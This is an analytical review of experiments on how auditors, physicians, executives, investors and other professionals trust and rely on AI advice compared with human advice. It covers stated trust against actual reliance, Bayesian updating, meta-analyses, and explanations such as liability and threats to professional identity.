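The researchers varied two things at random. Some auditors read that the evidence came from the firm's in-house valuation group, and others that it came from "Amadeus", the firm's own AI system. The evidence, the method behind it and the description of its accuracy were the same. The researchers also varied how the managers had updated the property values. In one version, the managers applied detailed market data uniformly. In the other, they relied on the judgement of loan officers and credit analysts, who used a variety of methods. The published paper calls these objective and subjective inputs. The managers' final figures were the same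 in both versions.

| How the managers made their estimate | Average adjustment, human specialist | Average adjustment, AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform use of market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Judgement of bank staff | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

An auditor who relied fully on the specialist would have proposed an adjustment of the full $28 million. Dividing each proposed adjustment by $28 million therefore gives something close to a weight of advice, except that the starting point is the managers' figure instead of the auditor's own first estimate. When the managers had used market data, the weight was about 0.71 for the human specialist's evidence and about 0.40 for the AI's. When the managers had relied on staff judgement, the weights were 0.79 for the human and 0.71 for the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

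This is algorithm aversion, but it appeared only when the managers had solid-looking evidence against the AI's. Auditors rated the quality of the managers' evidence higher when it came from market data, whichever specialist they had. But higher ratings went with smaller adjustments only among auditors who had the AI system. The AI label made auditors more willing to favor the managers' evidence over the AI's, but didn't seem to make the managers' evidence look better.

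This is worrying for audit quality because the uniform method was not safer. The managers could change the estimate for every loan by swapping one price index for another, so a biased estimate could look objective.

The $8.6 million gap in the market-data condition is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that the gap depends on the managers' inputs is weaker. The researchers report a p-value of 0.02 for this claim, but they used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed value is just under 0.05. They also excluded 29 auditors who could not say afterwards which version of the case they had read. Including those auditors raises the one-tailed value to 0.16. Excluding inattentive people reduces noise, but doing so after random assignment can leave groups that are no longer comparable.

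The evidence on stated trust is limited. Auditors rated their agreement that their firm viewed the source as credible, and the averages on a seven-point scale were 5.9 for the human specialist and 5.6 for the AI, which is not a reliable difference. An auditor can know that the firm has approved a system and still doubt it, so the ratings mainly confirm that the participants understood the case.

### More detailed explanations

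One possible reason for the discounting is that auditors cannot see how an AI system reached its figure. Jenny Ulla, a researcher on the 2022 paper, said in Gies Business' *In AI, we (sort of) trust* (2022) that accountants always have to justify, document and verify. If so, an auditor may have a professional reason to avoid an estimate nobody can explain, even if it is probably accurate.

*Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) tested whether a fuller explanation would help. The participants were 98 audit managers with about seven years' experience. In the case, an insurance company had set aside $560 million for future claims, but the audit firm's specialist thought the figure should be $588 million. The two sides disagreed about how much people would drive after the pandemic. The insurer expected mobility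 to stay 16% below its historical level, while the specialist expected only 10% below, which would mean more accidents.

The specialist was again either a human group or an AI system. Its memo briefly outlined the method, and one of its two versions added a section on the factors behind the mobility forecast.

| Specialist's memo | Average adjustment, human specialist | Average adjustment, AI system |
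|---|---|---|
| Brief | $19.2 million | $12.8 million |
| Detailed | $15.7 million | $16.7 million |

Auditors again relied less on the AI when the memo was brief, but this difference disappeared when the memo was detailed. Commerford and Holman suggest that people use the source as a shortcut when they have little information, and judge the reasoning instead when they can examine it.

About half of the convergence came from auditors relying less on the human specialist. The average adjustment across both sources was almost the same with the shorter and longer memos, at about $16 million. A firm that wants auditors to act on its specialists' warnings might therefore gain nothing overall from longer memos.

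These results are tentative. Neither the fall for the human specialist nor the rise for the AI is reliable on its own. The gap between the sources shrank by $7.4 million, and the reported test implies a 95% interval from about −$1 million to $16 million. Nearly one in five participants also misidentified their specialist when asked afterwards, which probably made any real difference harder to detect.

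The auditors' ratings again did not match their decisions. They agreed slightly more strongly that the AI was an approved source of evidence (6.2 out of 7, against 5.7 for the human), but those with the brief memo gave its evidence less weight.

The discounting may also depend on how secure auditors feel about their own skills. *How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026) describes two experiments in which experienced auditors in the Netherlands wrote about either their strongest or their weakest professional skill before working on an audit case. Those who wrote about a weakness discounted a specialist's AI-supported advice more heavily. The researchers write in ICPAS's *Digital Exclusives 2026* (2026) that they kept the specialist's qualifications and conclusions identical across conditions, and that apparent algorithm aversion may be self-protection.

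### Financial managers

Managers at audited companies responded differently from auditors. Estep, Griffith and MacKenzie (2024), in *How do financial executives respond to the use of artificial intelligence*, asked executives how far they would accept an auditor's correction to their company's accounts. In the fictional case, the auditor thought the company had overvalued a patent it owned and proposed a lower figure.

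Of the 115 participants, 62% were chief executives, chief financial officers or controllers, according to the Wisconsin School of Business' *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026). The researchers randomly varied whether the company had used an AI system or human specialists to value the patent, and whether the auditor had used an AI system or a human. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how reasonable the auditor's figure was, then decided how far to move towards it.

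When the company had used AI, participants rated the AI auditor's figure as more reasonable than the human auditor's and moved their valuation of the patent $1,045,391 further towards it. When the company had used human specialists, the auditor's use of AI made little difference to either measure.

Stated trust and reliance therefore matched in this experiment, and managers showed algorithm appreciation under one condition. The appreciation was fairly strong, because managers normally prefer higher valuations and these managers accepted a lower one. Estep explains in Goizueta Business School's *The Use of AI in Financial Reporting* that participants saw the auditor's figure as more accurate when both sides used AI. In her view, the company's own use of AI signaled that using it was acceptable.

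Managers may also want to be consistent, because rejecting a valuation on the grounds that an AI system produced it would cast doubt on the company's own valuation. The experiment cannot separate this motive from a real belief that AI is accurate.

In the experiment, researchers assigned the company's use of AI as part of a fictional case, so the result concerns what participants had just read, not their experience at work. It therefore does not show that managers at companies already using AI gain the most from AI audit data, as the Wisconsin School of Business concludes. Executives who have used AI for years and seen its errors might react differently.

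### Radiologists and other physicians

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) is the most careful comparison of stated trust and decisions in medicine. Its participants were 138 radiologists and 127 internal or emergency medicine physicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada. The internal and emergency physicians often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists.

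Each physician saw eight patients' X-rays, each with a short history and a proposed diagnosis. The diagnosis was right for six patients and wrong for two, chosen at random for each physician. Human experts had prepared all of the advice, but some physicians were told that it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and others that it came from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. The two descriptions used almost the same words and said that each source performed on a par with experts in the field. This design isolates the effect of the label better than the French experiment, in which the human expert also had a history with the company.

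For each patient, the physicians answered four questions on a seven-point scale: how much they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source and whether they would consult it again. The researchers averaged the answers into one rating of the advice's quality, so the rating reflects more than stated trust.

Radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points higher when it came from Dr. Johnson (95% interval roughly 0.24 to 0.82). The other physicians also rated it higher, by 0.22 points, but this could have been chance. The difference between the two groups could easily be chance too, so the experiment doesn't establish that radiologists are more averse to algorithms than the other physicians. Gaube and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in concluding that only the physicians with more expertise showed algorithm aversion.

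Unlike the recruiters, the physicians noticed that something was wrong with the incorrect advice. Radiologists rated it one point lower than correct advice, and the other physicians rated it 0.4 points lower. For radiologists, the label mattered about half as much as whether the advice was correct.

The radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI rather than a colleague, but the label made no reliable difference to their diagnoses or those of the other physicians. Radiologists' diagnoses were correct about 40 percentage points more often with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians' about 38 points more often.

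Gaube and colleagues offer several explanations. The difference in ratings may have been too small to affect a diagnosis, or the ratings may not have reflected what the physicians thought, perhaps because some gave the answer that seemed more acceptable. Physicians also had to enter a diagnosis immediately after reading someone else's, which could have steered where they looked, regardless of its source.

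The experiment had no group without advice, so it cannot show how many of the errors the advice caused. Some of the cases were hard, and some physicians would have missed the diagnosis without advice.

The researchers also grouped physicians by how they responded to two pieces of wrong advice. They called those who followed both "susceptible", a group that included 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the others. Another 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the others rejected both. These figures are weak evidence of gullible and critical personalities, because each physician saw only two wrong diagnoses and chance could produce similar results. Overall, the radiologists followed wrong advice about half the time. If each of them had a 50% chance of following each piece, about 25% would have followed both and 25% would have rejected both. A similar calculation fits the other physicians reasonably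 well. None of the characteristics the researchers measured, such as experience and attitude to AI, reliably predicted who was susceptible.

### The second X-ray experiment

Two years later, the group ran a similar experiment with 106 radiologists and 117 other physicians, reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023). It used the same two labels, but all the advice was correct. For half of each physician's patients, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area behind the diagnosis. The analysis covers six of the eight patients, because the other two could not have arrows or lost them through a technical fault.

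The paper's abstract states that physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice, but the results do not support this. The AI label raised the average rating by 0.03 points on the seven-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. Radiologists rated AI advice 0.02 points higher and the other physicians rated it 0.04 points lower. The discussion section correctly describes these results as no convincing evidence of either aversion or appreciation. It would therefore be wrong to cite the abstract as a reversal of the 2021 finding. The radiologists' preference for human advice disappeared, but they did not come to prefer AI advice.

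The label did have some effect on decisions. All of the advice was correct, so a physician could be right only by accepting it, and accuracy therefore directly measures reliance. Physicians who saw the AI label were right more often. Without arrows, their odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.1 times those of physicians who saw the human label (95% interval 1.2 to 3.6). With arrows, the same model implies a ratio of only about 1.2. The difference in accuracy was small, at 3 percentage points for radiologists and 4 for the other physicians, and neither figure is reliable when the two groups are analyzed separately. This is modest evidence of algorithm appreciation in physicians' decisions, although their stated views showed none.

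Radiologists also reported 0.32 points more confidence in their diagnosis when the advice was labeled as coming from AI. The researchers suggest that radiologists may expect an AI system to examine an image differently from a person, which would make agreement with it a more independent confirmation than agreement with a colleague.

To explain why the preference for the human disappeared, Gaube and colleagues compared the only condition the two experiments shared, correct advice without arrows. The human's average rating was almost the same in both (5.28 and 5.26), while the AI's was 4.96 in the first and 5.28 in the second. The first group had also seen two wrong diagnoses, and the researchers suggest that people forgive an AI's errors less easily than a person's, as Dietvorst and colleagues found with forecasts.

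The pattern fits that explanation well, since errors from Dr. Johnson did no comparable damage. But the physicians got no feedback, so the explanation can apply only to those who spotted the errors themselves. The second experiment also had different participants, with more years of experience. Randomly assigning physicians to see errors or not would test the explanation directly.

If the explanation is right, the findings of the 2023 experiment apply better to a physician's first week with a new system than to the years that follow. The advisor in the experiment was perfect, whereas a physician who uses a real system for months will see it make mistakes.

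### Investment experts

The experiments discussed so far tested whether professionals preferred one source to another. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* reports that this preference can depend on what the source recommends. It describes four studies of experts who evaluated investments with AI advice: two randomised experiments, a field study and a set of interviews.

AI advice against an investment significantly changed the experts' evaluations, but AI advice in favour of one did not. Human advice did not produce the same asymmetry, so the cause is unlikely to be a general tendency to take warnings more seriously than encouragement.

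The paper explains the result by distinguishing explicit from tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what someone can write down and check, such as a company's debts. Tacit knowledge is harder to put into words, such as a sense of whether a founding team will hold together. The experts believed that AI could use explicit knowledge well but doubted that it could use tacit knowledge.

Their reasoning was as follows:

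1. A good investment has to pass on both kinds of criteria.
2. A bad investment needs to fail on only one.
3. An AI system that uses only explicit knowledge can therefore establish that an investment is bad, but not that it is good.

When the AI recommended investing, the experts responded by examining the tacit criteria themselves, and then often disagreed with the AI.

This attitude is more selective than a general dislike of algorithms, and it is sensible if the experts are right about what AI can do. But it can still bias their decisions overall. Suppose an expert would fund 40 of 100 proposals alone, and an AI system recommends rejecting 20 of those 40 and funding 20 of the other 60. If she accepts half of the advice in each direction, the total stays at 40. If she accepts half of the negative advice and none of the positive, it falls to 30. A firm that introduced the system to find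 overlooked opportunities would then make fewer investments, and none of them would be in the opportunities the system found.

The experts' doubts about tacit knowledge may also become outdated quickly, because what AI systems can do has changed a great deal. A language model that reads interviews and pitch documents has access to material that a scoring formula did not. Investors may or may not have updated their beliefs to reflect these changes.

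The asymmetry could help explain results in other studies. An experiment in which the AI only warns, or only recommends, captures one side of it. In the audit cases, for example, the AI always challenged the managers' figure, and in the X-ray experiments it always proposed a diagnosis.

### National security professionals

In one experiment from their work on algorithm appreciation, Logg and colleagues compared 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the US government, with 301 people from an online panel. Both groups guessed a man's weight from a photograph and forecast three events of 2016 and 2017: whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in a year, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack, and whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union by a certain date.

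Everyone received the same numerical advice before giving a final answer. For the forecasts, the advice was labeled as coming from either an algorithm or the average forecast of people in a forecasting tournament.

The online panel gave more weight to the algorithm, as in the earlier experiments. The professionals heavily discounted both sources, with a weight of advice below the 0.30 typical of research on human advice. They relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, but the experiment does not show that they preferred the human source. The researchers did not ask either group how much they trusted the sources, so these decisions cannot be compared with stated trust.

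The professionals' reluctance to follow the algorithm's advice made their forecasts less accurate. Professionals and lay people were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but lay people were more accurate when it came from the algorithm.

That result depends on only three events, and the advice was better for some than for others. It put the chance of Tesla passing 80,000 cars at 20%, which was useful because Tesla fell short. It put the chance of Britain's departure at 54%, which is too close to even to offer much guidance. It put the chance of the sanctions at 12%, but they happened two days before the deadline, so ignoring the advice would have helped on that question. The professionals lost accuracy on average, but a different set of questions could have produced a smaller loss or none.

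A more recent experiment found something closer to aversion in computer security, although not among professionals. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) gave 57 master's students eight reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and attributed the final recommendation in each to a human expert or an AI algorithm. Students disagreed with the recommendation more often when it had the AI label. However, they judged AI and human recommendations to be equally biased, and the statistical test provided evidence of equivalence rather than just failing to find a difference.

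These students, like the auditors, gave the two sources similar ratings but followed the AI less. The researchers call the experiment preliminary and think its results may apply to junior analysts, who do the first screening of alerts. Experienced analysts could differ, and participants with more security expertise were more inclined to agree with the recommendations.

### Advice from language models

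Most of these experiments used fictional systems and took place before professionals had everyday experience of chatbots. Two newer studies used real output from language models, but neither is a full label experiment.

In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) asked 43 licensed psychologists and psychotherapists in Sweden to rate replies to letters from a newspaper advice column. Experts had written some of the replies for the column, and the others were generated with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The researchers lightly edited the AI-generated replies to remove obvious signs of their origin and did not tell the clinicians which replies were AI-generated.

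The clinicians rated the AI's replies at least as highly as the experts'. On a five-point scale for scientific quality, the AI averaged 3.5 and the experts 3.2, which is not a reliable difference. The AI did reliably better on two of three measures of empathy. When the clinicians guessed who had written each reply, they were right 45% of the time, no better than chance.

Their guesses were nevertheless closely related to their ratings. Replies they attributed to an expert averaged 3.8 for scientific quality, and those they attributed to AI averaged 2.9. For emotional empathy, the averages were 4.1 and 2.4. When asked to choose between two replies, they preferred the one they believed to be an expert's about 94% of the time.

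The researchers interpret this as a bias in favour of human experts, but the cause may equally run the other way. A clinician who thinks AI writes poorly will attribute a reply she dislikes to AI. This would produce the same correlation even if the supposed author had no effect on her opinion of the text. Only an experiment that assigns the authorship labels at random can distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the clinicians associated good advice with human authorship, and they were wrong about these replies. The clinicians made no decisions in the study, so it provides no evidence on reliance.

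*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measures reliance in detail but does not compare the AI with a human advisor. Its 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model's help. They accepted the model's correction 64.3% of the time when it was right (relative AI reliance) and resisted it 64.6% of the time when it was wrong (relative self-reliance).

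Those two scores add up to 1.29, well above the 1 that random switching would give, so the physicians could tell good advice from bad to a useful degree.

Citations changed the picture. The model cited sources for its answers, and the physicians judged whether each source supported the answer.

| Did the physician judge that a cited source supported the answer? | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Sum |
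|---|---|---|---|
| No | 34% | 92% | 1.26 |
| Yes | 77% | 35% | 1.12 |

With a supporting source, physicians accepted far more of the model's answers, both right and wrong. The sum of the rates at which they accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones fell slightly, so the citations mostly made physicians more willing to follow the model without making them better at telling when to. The physicians themselves judged whether a source was supportive, so part of the pattern may reflect answers they already found convincing. Even so, physicians who were right at first and then saw a wrong answer with an apparently supportive source abandoned the right answer about two-thirds of the time. Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses less often in the 2021 X-ray experiment, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

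These two studies each supply half of an experiment that would show whether the older results still hold. It would give working professionals the same language-model advice under an AI label and a human label, and record both their trust and their decisions.

In the table, "no difference" means no statistically reliable difference between the AI and the human source.

| Profession | Source | Year | Stated trust | Reliance |
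|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit seniors | Commerford and colleagues | 2022 | No difference (rating of the firm's view of the source) | Lower for AI, mainly when managers used objective inputs |
| Audit managers | Commerford and Holman | 2022 | No difference (rating of the source as approved evidence) | Lower for AI with a brief explanation, no difference with a detailed one |
| Financial executives | Estep and colleagues | 2024 | Higher for AI if the company used AI, otherwise similar | Higher for AI if the company used AI, otherwise no difference |
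| Radiologists | Gaube and colleagues | 2021 | Lower for AI | No difference |
| Internal and emergency physicians | Gaube and colleagues | 2021 | No difference | No difference |
| Radiologists and other physicians | Gaube and colleagues | 2023 | No difference | Slightly higher for AI (correct advice only) |
| Investment experts | *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* | Undated | Doubts about AI's use of tacit knowledge | AI advice had an effect only when it was against investing |
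| National security professionals | Logg and colleagues | 2019 | Not measured | Low for both sources |
| Psychologists and psychotherapists | Franke Föyen and colleagues | 2025 | Higher for advice they believed was an expert's | Not measured |
| Physicians with a language model | *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* | 2026 | No human source for comparison | Followed 64% of right corrections, resisted 65% of wrong ones |

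## When preferring the human expert is a mistake

Many researchers would call the auditors' discounting of AI evidence, and the radiologists' lower ratings of AI advice, a bias. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The advice is identical, whichever source it comes from.
2. The name of the source gives the professional no relevant information.
3. So a professional who weighs the advice differently because of the name is biased.

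In a label experiment, the first premise is true by design, but the participants usually don't know that. Identical advice can also be stronger evidence when it comes from one source than from another. If a new thermometer and one that has been in a drawer for twenty years both show 38.5 degrees, a nurse is right to trust the new one more.

The second premise is therefore the one to test, and it often fails because a source's name can be a clue to its accuracy. The French recruiters, for example, reasonably trusted an expert the company had used before over an unknown start-up's algorithm. The premise is more plausible in the X-ray experiments, which described both sources as performing as well as experts, though a radiologist could reasonably have doubted that description.

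Professionals may also infer from a source's name how much it knows about the particular case. At work, a colleague may have examined the patient or telephoned an applicant's former employer, while the AI system has only the record. Expecting the human to know more may therefore be reasonable everywhere outside an experiment, but professionals who bring that expectation into one will favour the human even though both sources have the same file.

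Finally, a name can indicate who is accountable. A specialist who signs a valuation has a reason to be careful and can answer questions about it later. Accountability may make the advice more accurate, but it also affects who gets blamed if the advice is wrong. That can matter to a professional even when the human and the AI are equally accurate.

A label experiment can thus show that the source made a difference, but not that the difference was irrational. To judge whether it was irrational, we also need to know how accurate the professional thought each source was, and whether she was right.

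### How far advice should change a belief

Suppose a professional has to choose between A and B, exactly one of which is correct. She gives B a 40% chance, and is then advised to choose B. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, tells her how far to move:

Odds of B after the advice = odds of B before the advice × (chance the advisor is right / chance the advisor is wrong)

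Her starting odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. If she thinks the human expert is right 80% of the time, she multiplies by 80 / 20 = 4 and gets odds of 2.67, or a probability of about 73%. She thinks the AI is right only 70% of the time, so the same advice from the AI should raise the probability to about 61%.

| Advisor | Accuracy | Odds multiplied by | Probability of B after the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
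| Human expert, as she sees it | 80% | 4.0 | 73% |
| AI, as she sees it | 70% | 2.3 | 61% |
| AI, if it is in fact right 85% of the time | 85% | 5.7 | 79% |

She gives identical advice different weights, but her reasoning is sound. If the AI is right 85% of the time, she should have moved to 79%, and her mistake was believing that its accuracy is 70%. Telling her to be less biased against machines would not help much, but showing her the system's record might.

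Another professional might know that the AI is right 85% of the time and still move only to 61%. Her mistake would be in how she uses the advice, which is what most people mean when they call algorithm aversion irrational. Some participants in the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues came close to this when they avoided a statistical model after watching it outperform a human forecaster. We can't tell from a difference in weight alone which of the two mistakes someone has made.

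The calculation assumes that the advisor is equally accurate whichever option is correct, and that the advisor's errors are independent of the professional's. If both relied on the same misleading document, the advisor's agreement would be weaker evidence.

In this example, the false belief does no harm, because 73% and 61% are both above 50% and she chooses B on either source's advice. In general, she should follow a recommendation for B if her first estimate for B is above 100% minus the advisor's accuracy. For the AI, that threshold is 30% based on the accuracy she believes it has, but 15% based on its true accuracy, so her mistake changes her decision only if she starts between 15% and 30%. If she starts at 25%, for instance, the AI's advice would raise her estimate to only 44% and she would reject it, although the correct figure is 65%. The same advice from the human expert would raise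 her estimate to 57%, and she would accept it.

This may be one reason why stated trust doesn't always match decisions. A rating scale can record a small difference in how accurate two sources seem, but that difference changes a choice between two options only if it moves someone past the point where they would switch. The radiologists who rated AI advice lower but followed it about as often as human advice could therefore have been consistent.

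### What the pooled experiments found

If preferences depend on beliefs about accuracy, people should prefer AI where they think it is more accurate than humans. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2025), a meta-analysis, tested a version of this idea by pooling the results of 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people favour AI only if AI seems more capable than humans at the task and the task doesn't seem to need personal treatment.

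When both conditions held, people favoured AI, with an average effect of d = 0.27 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise, they favoured humans, with an average effect of d = −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37). Here d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. A d of −0.50 means that if we picked one response to a human and one to an AI at random, the response to the human would be more favourable about 64% of the time.

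The detailed results in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* separate the conditions. These figures leave out eight outliers.

| How the task seemed to people | Average preference (d) |
|---|---|
| AI more capable, personal treatment unnecessary | 0.27 |
| AI more capable, personal treatment necessary | −0.43 |
| AI not more capable, personal treatment necessary | −0.36 |
| AI not more capable, personal treatment unnecessary | −0.47 |

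The second row is a problem for the idea that only accuracy matters. In those tasks AI seemed more capable, yet people still preferred a human by a fair margin. This could be the second kind of mistake, in which people know the better source and don't use it, or they could want something other than accuracy. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people resist AI in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis because they feel a human is better able to recognise their unique circumstances. A patient who wants a doctor to see her as an individual isn't misjudging which source is more accurate.

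Effects also vary widely around these averages. For the tasks in the first row, the researchers estimate that 80% of comparable studies would find an effect between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would find a preference for humans even on these tasks.

*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) reports a much smaller overall reluctance, d = −0.15 (−0.22 to −0.08), across 136 studies with 119,358 participants. The two results are compatible because the −0.50 excludes tasks in which people favoured AI, while the −0.15 averages over all tasks. The paper also reports that acceptance of AI rose by about 0.02 standard deviations a year. If that continued, the reluctance would disappear in seven or eight years, although a linear trend across such varied studies is a poor basis for a forecast.

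Just over half of those 287 effects concern AI that carries out a task by itself, which people accept less readily than AI that only advises. A rough calculation from the reported difference between the two gives an average of about −0.06 for advisory systems, which is close to no preference. Advisory systems are the relevant ones for a professional who makes the final decision.

People were also more accepting of AI in experiments that paid them for accuracy or good performance, which suggests that some of the reluctance is a preference people give up when it costs them money. However, these experiments probably differed from the others in other ways too, and the statistical adjustments may not have accounted for all of them.

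In a third meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, people who only evaluated advice showed no significant preference between human and AI content, but people who had to decide whether to follow it generally preferred human advice. This preference was weaker when the decision felt distant, for example because it had little personal relevance.

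This differs from the French recruiters, who rated the human higher but followed the algorithm at least as readily. The other two meta-analyses also found that people were, if anything, less favourable to AI in their behaviour than in their attitudes. In *From Tools to Agents*, the raw averages hardly differ (−0.12 for attitudes and −0.17 for behaviour), but behaviour is clearly less favourable once the analysis adjusts for other features of the studies. The recruiters' results therefore do not establish a general rule that people say they distrust AI but follow it in practice.

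### How much of this evidence comes from professionals

Very little of the evidence in the meta-analysis *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* appears to come from professionals. The supplement lists the included articles, none later than 2022, and judging by their titles, most are about consumers, patients, job applicants, news readers or people who meet robots. Exceptions include a study of teachers and the work by Logg and colleagues, which has a sample of national security professionals. The researchers tested whether it mattered that participants came from crowdsourcing sites, but not whether it mattered that they were professionals.

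Li and colleagues classed 117 of their 287 effects as professional based on where the AI is used, such as in a court, not on who took part. They found no difference in acceptance between these effects and the consumer ones, but the response of an online participant who imagines an algorithm advising a judge can count as professional. Only 7 of the 287 effects come from real-world settings rather than hypothetical ones.

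When Li and colleagues analysed the two settings separately, most of the AI system features that affected acceptance did so only in consumer settings. Perceived capability had the largest effect overall, but it also mattered more to consumers than to professionals. The belief-updating account describes how professionals ought to reason, but these results are a reason to be cautious about assuming that they do reason that way.

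The idea of personal treatment also doesn't apply neatly to professionals, because it is the patient or applicant who wants to be seen as an individual, while the doctor or recruiter receives the advice. A recruiter may still care about personal treatment, either for the applicant's sake or because she thinks an algorithm will miss what is unusual about a CV, but the second reason is again a belief about accuracy. Professionals are also decision-makers, which should make them favour human advice, but the consequences fall mainly on someone else, which should weaken that preference. The third meta-analysis therefore gives no clear prediction for them.

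### Reasons that apply to professionals

**Liability** is the most obvious reason for a professional to treat the two sources differently. Suppose a doctor thinks an AI system and a colleague are each right 70% of the time. In the example above, advice from either would raise her belief in B from 40% to 61%, and she would choose B. But if she expects her hospital to treat an error made on the AI's advice as twice as bad as any other error, she should follow the AI only if B is at least 67% likely. She therefore follows the colleague's advice and rejects the AI's.

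Her beliefs are not biased, and the decision is sensible for her career, but it is a mistake for the patient because a wrong diagnosis does the same harm whoever suggested it. The hospital's rules are at fault. Li and colleagues argue that professionals need to justify their decisions because they have to answer for them, but their analysis compares settings and does not isolate this cause. None of the experiments with auditors, doctors or investors varied who would be liable for an error, so liability has not been tested as an explanation.

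**Unexplained output** is a closely related problem, since it is hard to defend a figure that nobody can explain. Research has not clearly shown whether explanations help. The experiment that gave audit managers more detailed memos had only tentative results. *From Tools to Agents* found that making an AI system's workings available had no clear effect on acceptance, but only 7 of the 287 effects involved such a system, so this reflects a lack of evidence more than a negative result. Telling people which data the system used seemed to help slightly.

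**Tacit knowledge** is a better-supported reason for preferring the human expert, because the investment experts in *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* had doubts about AI's use of it. Those doubts are about AI's accuracy, so preferring the human expert because of them is a mistake only if they are false.

**A threat to professional identity** is different because it is unrelated to the quality of the advice. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on the experiments in which experienced auditors wrote about a strong or a weak skill before working on a case. The auditors mostly ranked analytical thinking and problem solving among their strongest skills and data analytics and IT among their weakest. Audit firms now emphasise these weaker skills.

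In the case, a client's managers had proposed a discount rate, which converts expected future income into a value today. A valuation specialist pointed out that the rate was aggressive. The researchers varied only how heavily the specialist had relied on AI.

Auditors who had written about a weak skill discounted advice that relied heavily on AI, and they considered the specialist less competent and the advice worse. Auditors who had written about a strong skill did not discount the advice. In a second experiment, some auditors wrote about a neutral subject, which according to Moone was what they had seen on their way to work. Auditors who had written about a strong skill gave AI-based advice more weight than this neutral group.

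This is the best evidence that some professionals' reluctance is a mistake. Writing about their own skills for a few minutes gives auditors no information about a specialist's advice, so it shouldn't change how much weight they give the advice. The auditors' lower ratings of the specialist also suggest that the threat worked at least partly by changing their beliefs about the specialist's competence. They may have judged the specialist less competent to protect their self-esteem, then reasoned correctly from that judgement. If so, the false belief is a product of bias, and the two kinds of mistake are hard to separate.

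Auditors pride themselves on scepticism, but those who dismissed the specialist's warning were sceptical of the wrong party and so accepted more of the managers' aggressive estimate.

It is less clear from the experiments how much weight auditors should have given the advice. The advice was always good, so any exercise that made auditors more receptive would have improved their decisions. If the specialist's AI-based advice had been wrong, the more confident auditors might have done worse than the neutral group. The advisor was also a person who used AI to varying degrees, and auditors might react differently to a system that advises them directly.

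Sebastian Stirnkorb, one of the researchers, suggests that auditors may often feel inadequate because their work trains them to look for faults. The difference between the neutral group and the group that wrote about a strong skill fits this suggestion, but it would also appear if the exercise made people overly receptive. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports a loosely related finding, that people favoured AI more in countries with low unemployment. Jackson Lu, one of its authors, thinks that people who fear being replaced by AI are less likely to embrace it. Countries differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

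### Have beliefs about accuracy kept up with the systems?

Suppose a doctor formed a correct view of diagnostic AI in 2022. If she hasn't revised it since, it may now be badly wrong, even though her only mistake was not checking whether it still held.

A study that Microsoft researchers published in *Science* in October 2026 indicates how large the change could be. Their system, MAI-DxO, diagnoses a patient step by step. Several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question the patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Park (2026), in *Better Than Doctors*, a Korean news report, gives the figures:

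| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, physicians without reference materials | 83% | 22% |
| The same cases, physicians with textbooks and internet search | 83% | 36% |
| Emergency admissions in the United States | 80% | 47% |

An earlier version of the study, from 2025, compared the system with 21 physicians who were not allowed to look anything up. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that physicians normally consult textbooks and colleagues, and that 21 generalists were too few for broad conclusions. The first objection was fair, since physicians with reference materials did considerably better, but the materials closed only 14 points of a 61-point gap.

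Given these accuracies, a generalist who routinely kept her own answer when she disagreed with the system would be making a serious mistake. In the hard cases, the system is wrong 17% of the time, so the physician can be right while the system is wrong in at most 17% of cases. If she is right in all of those, her 36% accuracy means that both are right in 19% of cases, and the system alone is right in 64%. Even on this assumption, which is the most favourable to the physician, the system is right in 64 / (64 + 17), or 79%, of the cases where exactly one of them is right. The same calculation for the emergency cases gives at least 73%.

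This doesn't mean she should prefer the system to a human expert. Park, citing the technology site TechCrunch, notes that the physicians in the comparison were generalists and internists, while specialists or teams of doctors normally handle cases this difficult. The study therefore provides little evidence about the choice between an AI system and an experienced specialist. The cases were also simulated, and a real patient's account of symptoms may be less clear than a written case. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

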